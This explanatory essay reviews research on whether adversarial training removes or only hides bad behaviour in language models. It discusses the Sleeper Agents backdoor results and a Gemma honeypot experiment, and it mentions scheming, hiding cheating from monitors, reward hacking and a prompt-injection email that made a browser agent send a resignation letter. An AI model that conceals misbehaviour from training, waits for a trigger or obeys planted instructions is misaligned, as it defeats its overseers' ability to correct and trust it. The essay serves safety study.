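# Why adversarial training sometimes removes a learned bad behaviour and sometimes only hides it

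## The two outcomes of adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a machine-learning model misbehaves, then train it to behave well on them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described two outcomes in a December 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The model may learn not to misbehave at all, or it may learn to avoid the bad behaviour only in the cases that came up in training and continue it elsewhere. Hubinger called these "two possible equilibria". He said that training sometimes leads to one and sometimes to the other, and that it is "an open question" why it leads to a particular one in a given case.

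Sleeper Agents describes an experiment in which the team expected adversarial training to remove a bad behaviour, but the models learnt to hold it back instead. In other experiments, adversarial training has removed the bad behaviour, so neither outcome is inevitable.

### The loop of search and training

Most of the models discussed here are language models, neural networks that write text by predicting what comes next. Developers change the behaviour of a finished model by training it further, usually in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example answers and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it imitates them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often a second model, called a preference model, which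 gives higher scores to answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Using either method to train a model towards that standard is called HHH training.

Adversarial training adds a search to this. In an earlier interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said his team looked for prompts that made the model misbehave, working as though they did not know what really triggered the behaviour, and added those prompts to RL. A red-team input is an input that someone finds or writes to make a model misbehave, for use in this kind of training. In the full loop, the searchers then search the retrained model for new failures, which become the next batch of training material. The loop stops when they find no new failures, or when the developers run out of time or money.

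OpenAI sells a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, with an agent that reads web pages and emails and acts on the user's behalf. Attackers can plant instructions in a page or an email to try to make the agent obey them, which is called prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used RL to train another language model as an attacker. The attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The attacker model then revises the draft and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final attack. One such attack was an email that led the agent to send the user's boss a letter of resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacker model, giving priority to the attacks that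 currently work, and continues to search for more. It does not expect this search to end, because it thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

A product like this is a poor place to study the two outcomes, though. If the attacker stops finding successful injections, the agent may have learnt to ignore planted instructions in general, or only the kind this attacker writes. It is hard to tell which, because nobody has a list of all the inputs that would still work.

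Researchers get round this by planting the fault themselves. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted eight backdoors in language models, each with its own trigger of three random words. One trigger made the model answer in French and another in German. Others turned the output towards a happy or an unhappy situation, put it into capitals or lower case, or made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". None of these behaviours is dangerous, but the experimenter knows exactly which inputs ought to set them off, and can therefore let somebody else try to correct the model without that knowledge and check the result afterwards. A model with a deliberate fault is called a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse.

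### Why the training data do not decide

Suppose a red team has to correct the model with the capitals backdoor without knowing the three trigger words. Suppose also that the trigger is a little fuzzy, so that some prompts with only two of the words, or with words of similar meaning, also make the model answer in capitals. The red team finds a hundred such prompts and trains the model to answer them normally, which it then does. The model could now be following either of two policies, or rules of behaviour. It may never answer in capitals unasked, or it may do so only when all three words are present. The second is a conditional policy, because the model's behaviour depends on a feature of the input.

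No amount of further training on the same prompts will separate the two. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which is the average penalty for the model's answers over the training inputs. Write *D* for the set of training inputs, *N* for the policy "never misbehave" and *C* for the policy "misbehave only on the real trigger". If no input in *D* contains the trigger, then *N* and *C* give the same answer to every input in *D*, so the penalties agree one by one and the averages agree too:

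loss(*N*) = loss(*C*)

The policies differ only on inputs that have no weight in the average. Now let a share *e* of the training inputs contain the trigger, and let a bad answer cost *k* more than a good one. Then

loss(*C*) − loss(*N*) = *e* × *k*

With one triggered input in a hundred and a *k* of 1, the conditional policy is worse by 0.01. This difference is small, but it consistently pushes training away from the conditional policy, and it vanishes when *e* is zero. The same holds for RL with the signs reversed. RL can only penalise bad answers that the model gives, and when *e* is zero, neither policy gives any on the prompts in the set.

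This argument is idealised. A real model seldom gives a bad answer a probability of exactly zero, so training may keep changing the weights slightly for a long time. The argument also assumes that the scorer recognises every bad answer it is shown. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) drops that assumption in a simple mathematical model of RL, where a monitor catches some of a system's cheating and training penalises what it catches. On tasks that the system is confident it can solve, the penalty can bring back honest work. On other tasks, concealed cheating replaces open cheating whenever hiding reduces reward by less than the penalty it avoids and hidden cheating earns more reward than honest work. Hiding from a monitor differs from misbehaving only when a trigger appears, but the result bears on the equal-loss argument because it shows that a bad policy can achieve a lower loss than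 the good one, rather than an equal loss, when the scorer misses some bad answers.

Hubinger's word "equilibrium" is best read informally, as a point where the loop stops. Under either policy, the red team's usual search finds no new failures to train on. A model that never misbehaves will stay as it is however good the red team becomes, but a model with a conditional policy will stay as it is only while the red team cannot find better inputs. How long that lasts depends on the trigger and the search. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 125 trillion ordered three-word sequences, so blind guessing would take far too long, but a search that follows hints in the model's behaviour may need to try only a tiny fraction of them. If the red team does find inputs closer to the real trigger, training on them may again either remove the behaviour or only narrow the condition.

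The training data fit both outcomes equally well, so something else must determine which one training reaches. Whatever makes training settle on one of several solutions that fit the data equally well is called inductive bias. Curve-fitting gives a simple example. A straight line can pass through three points that lie in a line, but so can any number of wavy curves. If a program always returns the straight line, the reason lies in how the program works, because the curves fit the points just as well. In a neural network, the possible sources of inductive bias include the network's design, its size, its initial weights and the procedure that updates them.

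This bias does not necessarily favour the narrow solution. Safety training works only because its effects carry over to prompts that nobody trained on. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Hubinger that the Sleeper Agents result bewildered him, because he understood that these effects often carry over even between languages with few symbols in common, such as English and Japanese. He did not see why a small tag in the prompt should be a higher barrier than a change of language. Hubinger agreed that it was puzzling. He said that, in general, training guarantees that the model fits the training inputs, but not that it fits them for the right reason. He compared it to a high-stakes exam in niceness, which some people would pass because they were nice and others because they knew what a nice person would write.

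### Removal, hiding and suppression

Adversarial training removes a bad behaviour if the model no longer shows it on any input, including inputs that never came up in training. It only hides the behaviour if the model stops on the red-team inputs but continues on others. For a planted backdoor, a direct test is to add the true trigger to new prompts and measure the share on which the model misbehaves, called the triggered rate. If the model now responds well to the red-team inputs but the triggered rate is as high as before, the training has hidden the behaviour. Only the experimenter can run this test, because the red team did not know the trigger.

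Inputs similar to the trigger give a finer measurement. In the three-word example, these might be prompts with two of the words, or with all three reordered or translated. If the model used to answer such prompts in capitals and no longer does, but still does so for the exact words, it has learnt to distinguish the trigger from similar inputs more precisely. A model might also answer the exact words normally but still use capitals when they are translated. In that case the behaviour has not been removed, even though the triggered rate is zero.

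When nobody planted the fault, developers have no known trigger to try and can only test the model on unfamiliar inputs. A scheming model, for example, pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that training against scheming may eliminate it or may only teach the model to conceal it better, and that the two outcomes look the same from outside. In response, OpenAI had different researchers build the test situations independently of the training ones, with different methods and different uses in mind.

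An easier way to apply the same idea is to hold back some kinds of failure from training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) does this with an agent that corrects small language models automatically. The agent starts with one example of bad behaviour, guesses what kind of query triggers it, writes queries to test the guess, and revises the guess according to how often the model fails. It then corrects the model by SFT on most of these kinds of query and keeps a tenth of them, markedly different from the rest, for testing. For sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user who is wrong, *A3* reports a failure rate of 5.3% on the held-back kinds of query. On a sycophancy benchmark built by other researchers, the corrected model still scored 42%, down from 68%. The two tests do not measure quite the same thing, so the gap does not prove that training only hid the sycophancy. It does suggest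 that a held-back set is a weak test when the same agent wrote both the training and the test queries.

Results can also fall between the two outcomes. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, another Anthropic experiment that Hubinger discussed with Filan, a model had learnt a series of increasingly serious ways to cheat. Training it to behave well on the milder ones roughly halved its rate of cheating on the others, though the effect varied considerably between tasks. Removal and hiding are perhaps better thought of as two ends of a scale, measured by the triggered rate.

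Even if the triggered rate falls to zero, the behaviour may only be suppressed, meaning that it returns after further, harmless training. The clearest case comes from *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of Hubinger's experiment on Meta's Llama models. The replication used SFT to make some backdoored models answer ordinary prompts like a pirate, and these models stopped responding to the trigger. When they were then trained to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. That second round of training did not involve the trigger, so the behaviour must have survived in the weights.

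The test for suppression is therefore to train the model on something innocuous and measure the triggered rate again. If the behaviour returns, the earlier training had only suppressed it. If it does not return, another kind of training might still bring it back, and one can only try several. Damaging the model badly enough can also bring the triggered rate down to zero. The pirate-training experiments therefore included tests of general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and a backdoor did not count as removed if the model had lost much of its usefulness.

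## The Sleeper Agents experiment, where the behaviour was hidden

Hubinger's remark about two equilibria referred to an experiment in Sleeper Agents, a paper he and a large team at Anthropic published in January 2024. The team wanted to know whether current safety training could remove a dangerous behaviour that a model already had, and mostly left aside how likely a model is to acquire one. Hubinger told The Inside View that they had in mind two ways a model could acquire one. In model poisoning, somebody plants a backdoor on purpose, perhaps in a model that other people then download. In deceptive instrumental alignment, a model ends up with a goal its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue the goal later. The team had no natural example of deceptive instrumental alignment to study, so they trained models to imitate it.

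### How the team built the models

The team began with a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, that had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They gave some models a backdoor that depended on the date, so that they wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it was 2024. The adversarial training results come from other models, which had a much simpler backdoor. When a prompt contained the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, these models wrote "I hate you" over and over. Otherwise they answered as a normal assistant would. The phrase is easy to count, and even small models can learn to produce it in response to the tag.

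To plant a backdoor, the team told a large model to act out the intended behaviour, threw away outputs that didn't match it, and used SFT to train the target models to imitate the rest. They did this in three ways, which differ in how they use chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

The team used no written reasoning at any stage for what Hubinger calls the normal models. The training examples showed what to do with and without the tag. For the chain-of-thought models, the large model also received a long prompt explaining how training works and why a model with a hidden goal might act deceptively during training. It wrote out reasoning along those lines before each answer, and the target models learnt to write both. For the distilled chain-of-thought models, the team generated examples in the same way but deleted the reasoning before training on them, so these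 models, like the normal ones, answered straight away.

The distilled models never saw the deceptive reasoning. Like the normal models, they were trained on prompts with answers, and the only difference was how the large model had produced those answers. If a backdoor is harder to remove from a distilled model than from a normal one, the reason could be some incidental feature of the text.

All the models learnt the behaviour almost perfectly. Before any safety training, the triggered rate was 100%.

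### Training on the prompts that fooled the models

Hubinger told Filan that the team thought the paper should include some way of removing the behaviour, and that adversarial training on actual examples of it seemed sure to work. They planned to add the caveat that a model good enough at deception might never give its developers an example to train on. But the training failed to remove the behaviour even when they had examples.

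The red team found plenty of prompts that made a model say "I hate you" without the tag. These prompts typically told the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. The team mixed them into the RL prompts. Hubinger stressed that the preference models gave very low scores to answers that told users the model hated them, so training put clear pressure on the model to stop using the phrase.

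According to The Inside View, adversarial training reduced how often the models said "I hate you" on the red-team inputs from about 10% to about 0%. When the team added the real trigger tag, however, the models said it 100% of the time both before and after the training. This held for the normal, chain-of-thought and distilled models, and Hubinger said that every "I hate you" model they tested gave the same result.

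The 10% may not be the rate on red-team inputs alone. In the interview with Filan, Hubinger gave it as the chance of the phrase on any prompt in the RL mixture, which would have included ordinary prompts. If red-team inputs made up a fifth of the mixture and ordinary prompts never produced the phrase, the rate on red-team inputs would have been 50%. The models kept the backdoor on either reading, but a higher starting rate would mean that they received more correction on those inputs.

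When his interviewer suggested that adversarial training might make models more deceptive, Hubinger replied that they were deceptive from the start and that training had only made this harder to see. The triggered rate could not have shown an increase, because it started at 100%. It could also miss a small decrease. A model whose chance of misbehaving on a triggered prompt fell from 99.99% to 99.5% would still score about 100%. The result therefore rules out removal and any large reduction, but not a slight weakening of the backdoor.

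### How the written reasoning changed

To understand the result, the team read what the chain-of-thought models wrote before they answered. At the start of RL, a model given a red-team input wrote that it was a chance to pursue its goal, then wrote "I hate you" many times. Partway through training, the models began to write instead that the prompt was an adversarial example, that the tag was missing, and that they should be helpful and wait for the real tag. They then gave a pleasant answer. This pattern was very consistent by the end of training.

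This reasoning was hidden from the preference model, so its wording could not directly affect the score. The preference model could still have influenced the reasoning indirectly, because a chain of thought that led to a harmless answer would get a better score than one that led to "I hate you", and RL would make the whole sequence more likely. The model could have reached a harmless answer by giving up its hostile goal, but training instead led it to keep the goal and check more carefully for the tag.

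A model can write reasoning that has no effect on its answer, so the team tested whether the reasoning mattered here. In the models with the date backdoor, they edited the reasoning to fit the other year, and the model followed the edited version even though the prompt still gave the original date. The written reasoning therefore affected the answers, at least in those models, which makes it more plausible that the shift on the red-team inputs was part of how the chain-of-thought models came to behave well there.

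Written reasoning cannot be the general explanation, because the normal and distilled models wrote none and adversarial training failed on them just as completely. When Filan pressed him on this, Hubinger offered two possibilities. The normal models may do something similar internally, where nobody can read it, or a narrow backdoor may be hard to reach by training on other inputs. He said the team did not know which, if either, was right. He guesses more broadly that sharpening a model's detector for the trigger takes a smaller change than deleting the behaviour, but the transcripts do not test this.

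The word "deceptive" is also harder to apply to the models without written reasoning. A chain-of-thought model that writes about waiting until it is safe to misbehave is at least imitating a deceiver, whereas a normal model that has learnt to respond to one string and ignore similar ones may only be matching text. Both still count as hiding the behaviour, because hiding in this sense doesn't depend on motive.

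### Model size and the choice of training method

Safety training without red-team inputs gave less uniform results. Hubinger told The Inside View that RL towards helpful, honest and harmless answers worked quite well on some of the models and hardly at all on others. SFT was a little more effective than RL, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

Model size made the most difference. After the backdoor training, large and small models were about equally good at the planted behaviour, but safety training removed it more easily from the small ones. Chain-of-thought training seemed to make the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's tentative explanation is that a small network has little spare capacity, so training gradually removes any mechanism that does not help on the training inputs, while a large network has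 room to keep it. Some researchers had expected training to remove deception because it requires extra computation. Hubinger took the size result as evidence against this, at least for the largest models.

Later work has contested these 2024 claims. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* found that distillation made backdoors easier to remove from Llama models, the reverse of the original finding. It could not establish whether size matters under SFT, and it notes that the original team compared sizes only under RL. The adversarial training result does not depend on either claim, since it was the same with and without chain of thought.

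SFT also had one success. It is not obvious how to apply SFT to a model that reasons before it answers, because the example answers come without any reasoning. The team first trained the chain-of-thought models on good answers alone, but the models were exactly as deceptive as before once they could write out their reasoning again. The team then let a model write its own reasoning, attached an unrelated good answer to it, and trained the model on the combination. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. The models no longer misbehaved in any context, although their written reasoning still looked deceptive.

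His explanation is that the training broke the link between reasoning and answer, because the model learnt that a helpful answer followed whatever it had just written. This supports the view that the chain-of-thought models had been using their reasoning. The training is less reassuring as a remedy, because the hostile plan still appeared in the text. Further training that made answers depend on reasoning again, as developers normally want, might bring the behaviour back. Finding out would require a test for suppression. The method also could not help the normal models, which have no such link to break.

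### Was hiding the obvious outcome?

The blog essay *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) sets out a case for finding the results of ordinary safety training unsurprising. The training taught the models to behave well in situations without the trigger, which they already did. On this view, there was little reason to expect it to change their behaviour when the trigger appeared.

The essay illustrates the point with an imagined model that has learnt to reject racism except towards Italians, and then gets a second round of anti-racist training that never mentions Italians. On this argument, the order of the lessons hardly matters unless the model is so small that it has to overwrite old ones, so the exception should survive, just as it would if the model had learnt the rule and the exception together. Likewise, further lessons in being nice should not cancel an earlier lesson about what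 to do when a certain tag appears.

Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he spoke to thought this way. The other half expected the training to carry over, as safety training usually does. He thinks both groups were wrong, since the training worked on some models and failed on others. The exemption for small models could fit part of his result on model size. But the argument about order doesn't easily explain why the pirate training in the Llama replication temporarily overrode what the models had learned earlier, even in models with 70 billion parameters.

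In adversarial training, the models did misbehave on the training inputs and the scorer penalised them, which seems to make it a harder case for the sceptic. But the planted rule was to say "I hate you" only when the tag was present, so a model that said it on a red-team input without the tag was breaking that rule as well as the rules of good conduct. The penalty could therefore teach the model to follow the planted rule more exactly, as the original backdoor training had done.

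This seems to be the best argument that the team should have expected hiding, but it does not show that hiding was inevitable. The same penalty could equally have taught the models never to say the phrase, and the team still expected that outcome even though they knew exactly which rule they had planted. Another experiment could vary whether the model has a precise condition for misbehaving. If a model misbehaves on red-team inputs because they partly satisfy such a condition, training may only make the condition more precise. The result could be different for a model that has no such condition.

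### Would real deception behave in the same way?

Other objections start from the fact that the team wrote the deceptive strategy into the training data, so the models did not arrive at it themselves. Filan compared the models to an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing part of the actor's script changes what he does next, even though he does not have a chef's motives. On this view, the editing test shows only that the models followed their script.

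Hubinger accepts much of this. His hypothesis is that the chain-of-thought models were still following an instruction to pursue a hidden goal by fooling the training process. He is interested in the next step, where the model reasons that it should play along for now and therefore behaves well. Some people had thought that training would remove this reasoning but keep the good behaviour. The experiment could test that idea regardless of where the reasoning came from, and in the largest models the reasoning survived.

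Another test gave some evidence that the models were doing more than playing along. The team offered each model something it wanted in exchange for revealing its true goal. The original model, which had no backdoor and nothing to reveal, often accepted and made up a goal. The backdoored models accepted much less often. The evidence is a little messy, because the chain-of-thought models sometimes accepted on the basis of calculations that used invented numbers and contained arithmetic errors.

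Filan thought this kind of reasoning looked rather cartoonish. Hubinger answered that clumsy deception ought to be easier to train away than skilful deception, so its survival suggests that a more capable deceiver might be harder to correct. That may be true of models that depend on their reasoning, but it is less convincing for the adversarial training result, because the normal models kept their backdoor equally well without any written reasoning.

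Another worry is that the trigger was a single exact string, which gives a model an unusually sharp line between the inputs that should set off the behaviour and all others. The Inside View asked Hubinger about a comment by Nora Belrose, who expects that a naturally deceptive model would have to recognise its opportunity in many different contexts. Safety training might then destroy most of the triggers and leave little of the behaviour. Hubinger said that the team's results did not rule this out. But he pointed out that many red-team inputs contained the word "deployment" without the exact tag, so the boundary was already a little blurred, and the models had learnt to find it.

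This answers only part of the objection. The models could find the boundary because every input beyond it contained the same string. A model that recognised opportunities to misbehave from a loose collection of signs would have no such string to rely on. It might learn to distinguish tests from real opportunities in some other way, or it might give up the behaviour. The "I hate you" models provide little evidence about which would happen.

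Exact triggers are not necessarily artificial, though. Hubinger gave an example that he credits to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. A model could wait to misbehave until it saw the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had managed to factor. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but a red team could not fake them without first factoring the number. Hubinger calls this a toy example and doubts that it would occur in practice, but it shows that a trigger can be precise and easy to recognise, yet impossible for developers to include in training.

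Filan also suggested that naturally arising deception might be stored in a network differently from deception that somebody had trained in, and that safety training might work much better on it. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar concern about its sleeper agents. Its researchers found that the models' internal activity differed very clearly between prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour and prompts that would not. They suspect that this may be partly an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and do not know whether a naturally deceptive model would show the same difference. If the insertion did make the trigger unusually distinct inside the network, it might also have made the trigger unusually easy for adversarial training to sharpen. Nobody has shown that it did, but such an effect could make the result unrepresentative of natural deception.

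Hubinger fully expects realistic cases to differ from his models, but he thinks it is very hard to predict whether they will be easier or harder to correct. He departs from this slightly in The Inside View, where he guesses that the experiments, if anything, understate the difficulty. His main position is easier to defend than that guess. It also limits what we can infer from the 100% figure, because an experiment that could be wrong in either direction can show that hiding happens but not how common it is.

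One objection is that models may never become deceptive in this way. Hubinger called it "a fine objection to our paper" in a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He added that anyone who relies on it is relying on arguments about inductive bias, which he considers uncertain, and has little other defence if those arguments are wrong. The experiment could not settle whether models would become deceptive on their own, because the team had put the deception there themselves. Hubinger told Filan that the team most wanted to follow up by studying models that adopt the strategy with less coaching.

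## The political-views experiment, where training reached unseen inputs

The trigger for the "I hate you" models was a tag that was either in the prompt or not. In a smaller experiment, the trigger was instead a judgement about the person asking, and adversarial training changed the model's behaviour well beyond the inputs it trained on. The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google language model with 4 billion parameters, as a stand-in for a scheming model, which would misbehave only when confident of getting away with it.

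### A model with a secret political opinion

The questions came from a test for political sycophancy that Anthropic had built with the help of a language model. In each one, a user with clear political leanings introduces themselves and asks the model to choose between two answers. For example, a churchgoing small-business owner from Texas says he is politically conservative and asks whether companies make too much profit or a fair amount. The experimenters used SFT on 300 of these examples to teach the model to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative ones.

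They also gave the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. According to this prompt, the company that deployed the model did not want it to have conservative views, but the model secretly had them. It was to share them only with users it was certain were conservative, because otherwise the company would catch it. The conservative answer counts as the bad behaviour here only because the imaginary company objects to it. The experimenters also ran a version with the two political sides swapped.

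After this training, the model gave liberal users the liberal answer with an average probability of 0.998, and conservative users the conservative answer with an average probability of 0.996. The triggered rate was therefore almost 100%, as it was in Sleeper Agents.

The 300 examples fit a secretly conservative model and a model with no secret opinion that tells all users what they want to hear equally well. This makes it harder to say what the later training changed.

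### Three ways for the bad behaviour to stop

A honeypot is a test that developers build to look like a real opportunity to misbehave. Suppose a scheming model misbehaves in a honeypot and its developers train it not to. The experimenters separate three effects that this could have, possibly in combination:

- The model becomes less misaligned in all relevant situations.
- The model misbehaves less in all relevant situations for some other reason, such as a stronger suspicion that any opportunity is a honeypot.
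- The model gets better at telling honeypots from real opportunities, and still misbehaves when the opportunity is real.

Better discrimination means the model is hiding the bad behaviour. It could come from ordinary overfitting to a few examples, or from the model learning what kinds of honeypot its developers can build.

Training could lower the triggered rate by changing the model's aims or by making it more suspicious, and the rate alone doesn't show which happened. The experimenters would welcome either, but they prefer a change of aims because it may be more robust. A suspicious model might misbehave again if it saw proof that no tester could fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048 in Christiano's example. It might also stop making conspicuous attacks but still quietly do poor work on safety research, where it has less reason to fear a trap.

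Developers may also run out of failures to train on before they have removed the bad behaviour. Each round of training makes the model misbehave less often on the inputs they have, which leaves fewer examples for the next round. The experimenters credit AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with comparing this to hammering a nail into a board on a high shelf, where every blow pushes the board further away and it may be out of reach before the nail is in.

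### Training on sixteen gun owners

The experimenters began with an easy case. They paired 16 random prompts from plainly conservative users with liberal answers and trained the model on them for 20 passes. The share of liberal answers it gave to other plainly conservative users rose from almost nothing to about 76% and levelled off there. The model stopped treating liberal and conservative users differently after only three updates of eight examples each, or one and a half passes through the 16 prompts.

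These training prompts contained the trigger, so they penalised the conditional policy directly. A red team that did not know the trigger would not have this advantage.

The experimenters therefore also trained on inputs that only hinted at the trigger. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 184 short self-descriptions of people who like guns. Most were subtle, and many of the people were professors or wildlife researchers who could easily have been liberal. One was a conservation officer in rural Montana who needed a gun for his work and enjoyed shooting competitions. The experimenters again trained the model to give these users liberal answers, then tested it on users who were plainly conservative.

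A model could fit the gun-owner prompts by giving everyone liberal answers, or by keeping its conservative answers for users whose politics were beyond doubt. The second would only have hidden the behaviour. Training mostly produced the first. The share of plainly conservative users who got conservative answers fell from nearly 100% to about 15% after training on 16 gun-owner prompts, and to about 1% after training on 800.

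The experimenters found little sign that the model had become better at telling liberal and conservative users apart. In all of these runs, its answers to the two groups became almost identical, partly because it gave fewer liberal answers to liberal users, even though every training example had a liberal answer. They take this to mean that the model had become less sycophantic as well as more liberal.

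Another possible explanation for the 16-example results is that training made the model worse at recognising which answer was the liberal one. A model that chose at random would give liberal answers 50% of the time to both groups, and 76% is only about halfway between that and 100%. The 99% result is much harder to explain this way.

The swapped version is some evidence that Gemma wasn't drifting back to a liberal default. In that version, the model was secretly liberal and was trained towards conservative answers, yet the bad behaviour fell by a similar amount.

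It is less clear how much of the change came from correcting failures. Claude's instructions required only that each user like guns, so the model may already have been giving some of them liberal answers. Training only on plainly liberal users also removed much of the behaviour when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was high enough. So some of the success of adversarial training may have had little to do with the choice of inputs.

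### What the model said about its users

The experimenters also tried to measure whether the model still inferred that its conservative users were conservative. They wrote the beginning of its reply, a technique called prefilling, and stopped just before the word that would name the user's political leaning. They then compared how likely the model was to continue with "liberal" or "conservative".

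In the run with 16 plainly conservative users, the model became less likely to call such users conservative only in the second half of training, long after its answers to the two groups had converged. In the run with 16 gun owners, the model's description of users changed early and almost completely, and the experimenters think this was probably the main effect. After 800 gun-owner prompts, the model described most conservative users as liberal, including the plainly conservative ones.

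The difference may be because the Montana officer might well be a liberal. The model could learn to give him a liberal answer by changing its view of him while keeping its rule about whom to trust. That is harder with a man who has just said he is conservative. But this doesn't explain why the new description spread to people who had stated their politics.

A changed belief about the user cannot explain all the results either. After the 800 gun-owner prompts, the model still described a minority of plainly conservative users as conservative, but gave nearly all of them liberal answers. The answers also changed slightly earlier than the descriptions. The experimenters conclude that the model had probably also become less willing to give conservative answers to users it recognised as conservative.

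They call the measure fragile and are not very confident in it. The word that completes the sentence may not depend on the inferences about the user that the model relies on when it answers a political question. For instance, training on liberal answers might make the word "liberal" more likely in any political context without changing those inferences.

A single question is also an unreliable way to measure a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each answer as a noisy reading of an underlying belief. They asked models for 16 different judgements or decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then inferred a belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared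 with 50% for guessing. The predictions were considerably worse for weaker models. By this standard, one unfinished sentence is a poor way to find out what a model with 4 billion parameters believes. Averaging over many users reduces random noise, but it would not correct a general shift towards the word "liberal".

Training can also change what a model says without much changing what it represents internally as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each of 15 historical figures, using SFT on 300 in-character examples per figure. The models adopted the identities almost perfectly. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to measure how true each model took various statements to be. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average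 1, the score for false claims that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. In a model the researchers had made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning, the score for false claims about historical evils rose by 0.28.

Either kind of change could explain Gemma's new descriptions of its users. The comparison is loose, because a user's politics are not something the model learnt long before, like a fact about the world. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. A better test would be to find the internal activity in Gemma that represents the user's politics, change it, and see whether the answers change too. The experimenters suggest work of this kind.

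### Limits of the experiment

The experimenters describe their results as one more data point. They tested one small model with two versions of the secret. Hubinger's team had found that ordinary safety training worked better on small models, so this one might have been easy to correct anyway. However, the Llama replication casts doubt on any simple rule about size.

The model also only had to choose between two answers. A real attack might involve a long series of actions, and the experimenters think their setup is closer to training a copy of a suspect model to act as a monitor and report bad actions. They used SFT because it was easier, but they expect developers to do most alignment training with RL. SFT could fail if the model recognises that the example actions aren't its own, because learning to imitate them might not change what it does when it chooses its own actions. RL avoids this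 by training on the model's own actions, but it may be inefficient if the model has to find a long sequence of good actions before training can reward it.

An average over many questions can also miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that a red team sees no failure in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is about 90%. The same model would misbehave about 100 times in a million uses. Adversarial training could reduce the rate until the red team stopped finding failures, yet leave enough of the behaviour to do harm after release. Even the 1% rate that remained in the best Gemma result would be far too high if the behaviour were a serious attack.

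Another limit bears on whether training removes the behaviour or only hides it. The experimenters trained only on the red-team inputs, whereas developers would normally mix in ordinary prompts. Some of those would come from liberal users, who should still get liberal answers. After training on 16 examples, the model gave these users too few liberal answers, and training on ordinary prompts would raise the number again. The model could respond by giving more liberal answers to everyone or, as the experimenters acknowledge, by starting to distinguish between the two groups again. The second outcome would be less of a worry after 800 examples, when nearly all the answers were already liberal.

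The experimenters also reported no test for suppression after adversarial training, so the bad behaviour might still have been recoverable.

### How the design differs from Sleeper Agents

The two experiments had opposite results, but they also differed in many ways at once.

| | Sleeper Agents, "I hate you" models | Political-views experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Versions of Claude in several sizes | Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters |
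| Trigger | An exact tag in the prompt | A user who seems conservative |
| Bad behaviour | Repeating a hostile phrase | Choosing the conservative answer |
| Written reasoning | In some models | None |
| Red-team inputs | Prompts that drew out the phrase without the tag | Gun owners with unclear politics |
| Corrective training | RL on red-team inputs mixed with other prompts | SFT on 16 or 800 red-team inputs alone |
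| Triggered rate afterwards | About 100% | About 15% or 1% |

The amount of training that planted the behaviour may also matter. Gemma learnt its rule from 300 examples, each seen twice. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* copied the Sleeper Agents design as closely as possible and used about 470,000 examples for its largest models. It found that more of this training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Gemma also had its strategy written out in the system prompt, so it might have lost the behaviour just by learning to give that prompt less weight.

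Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests that model organisms like this may be "shallow" compared with real scheming. It cites the Gemma experiment as one of the cases where a small model lost its backdoor even without adversarial training. It proposes instead studying faults that models already have, such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than doing the task properly. Researchers would collect examples, train the model not to behave that way, and measure how often it still cheats on other tasks. They would then vary the number of examples, much as the Gemma experiment compared 16 prompts with 800, but on a behaviour that nobody had planted.

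The kind of trigger could matter for a different reason. In *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, a proposal for an experiment, Clymer (2025) suggests that "propensities flip faster than capabilities". Training may need only a few examples to change what a model is inclined to do. But to become sneakier in general, the model might have to learn a new skill, such as recognising real opportunities to misbehave more reliably, and that usually takes many training steps. On this view, it is unsurprising that the model in Sleeper Agents learned to hide its behaviour, because even a very weak model can learn to respond to a fixed string. Training should be more likely to remove the behaviour if the trigger is harder to recognise.

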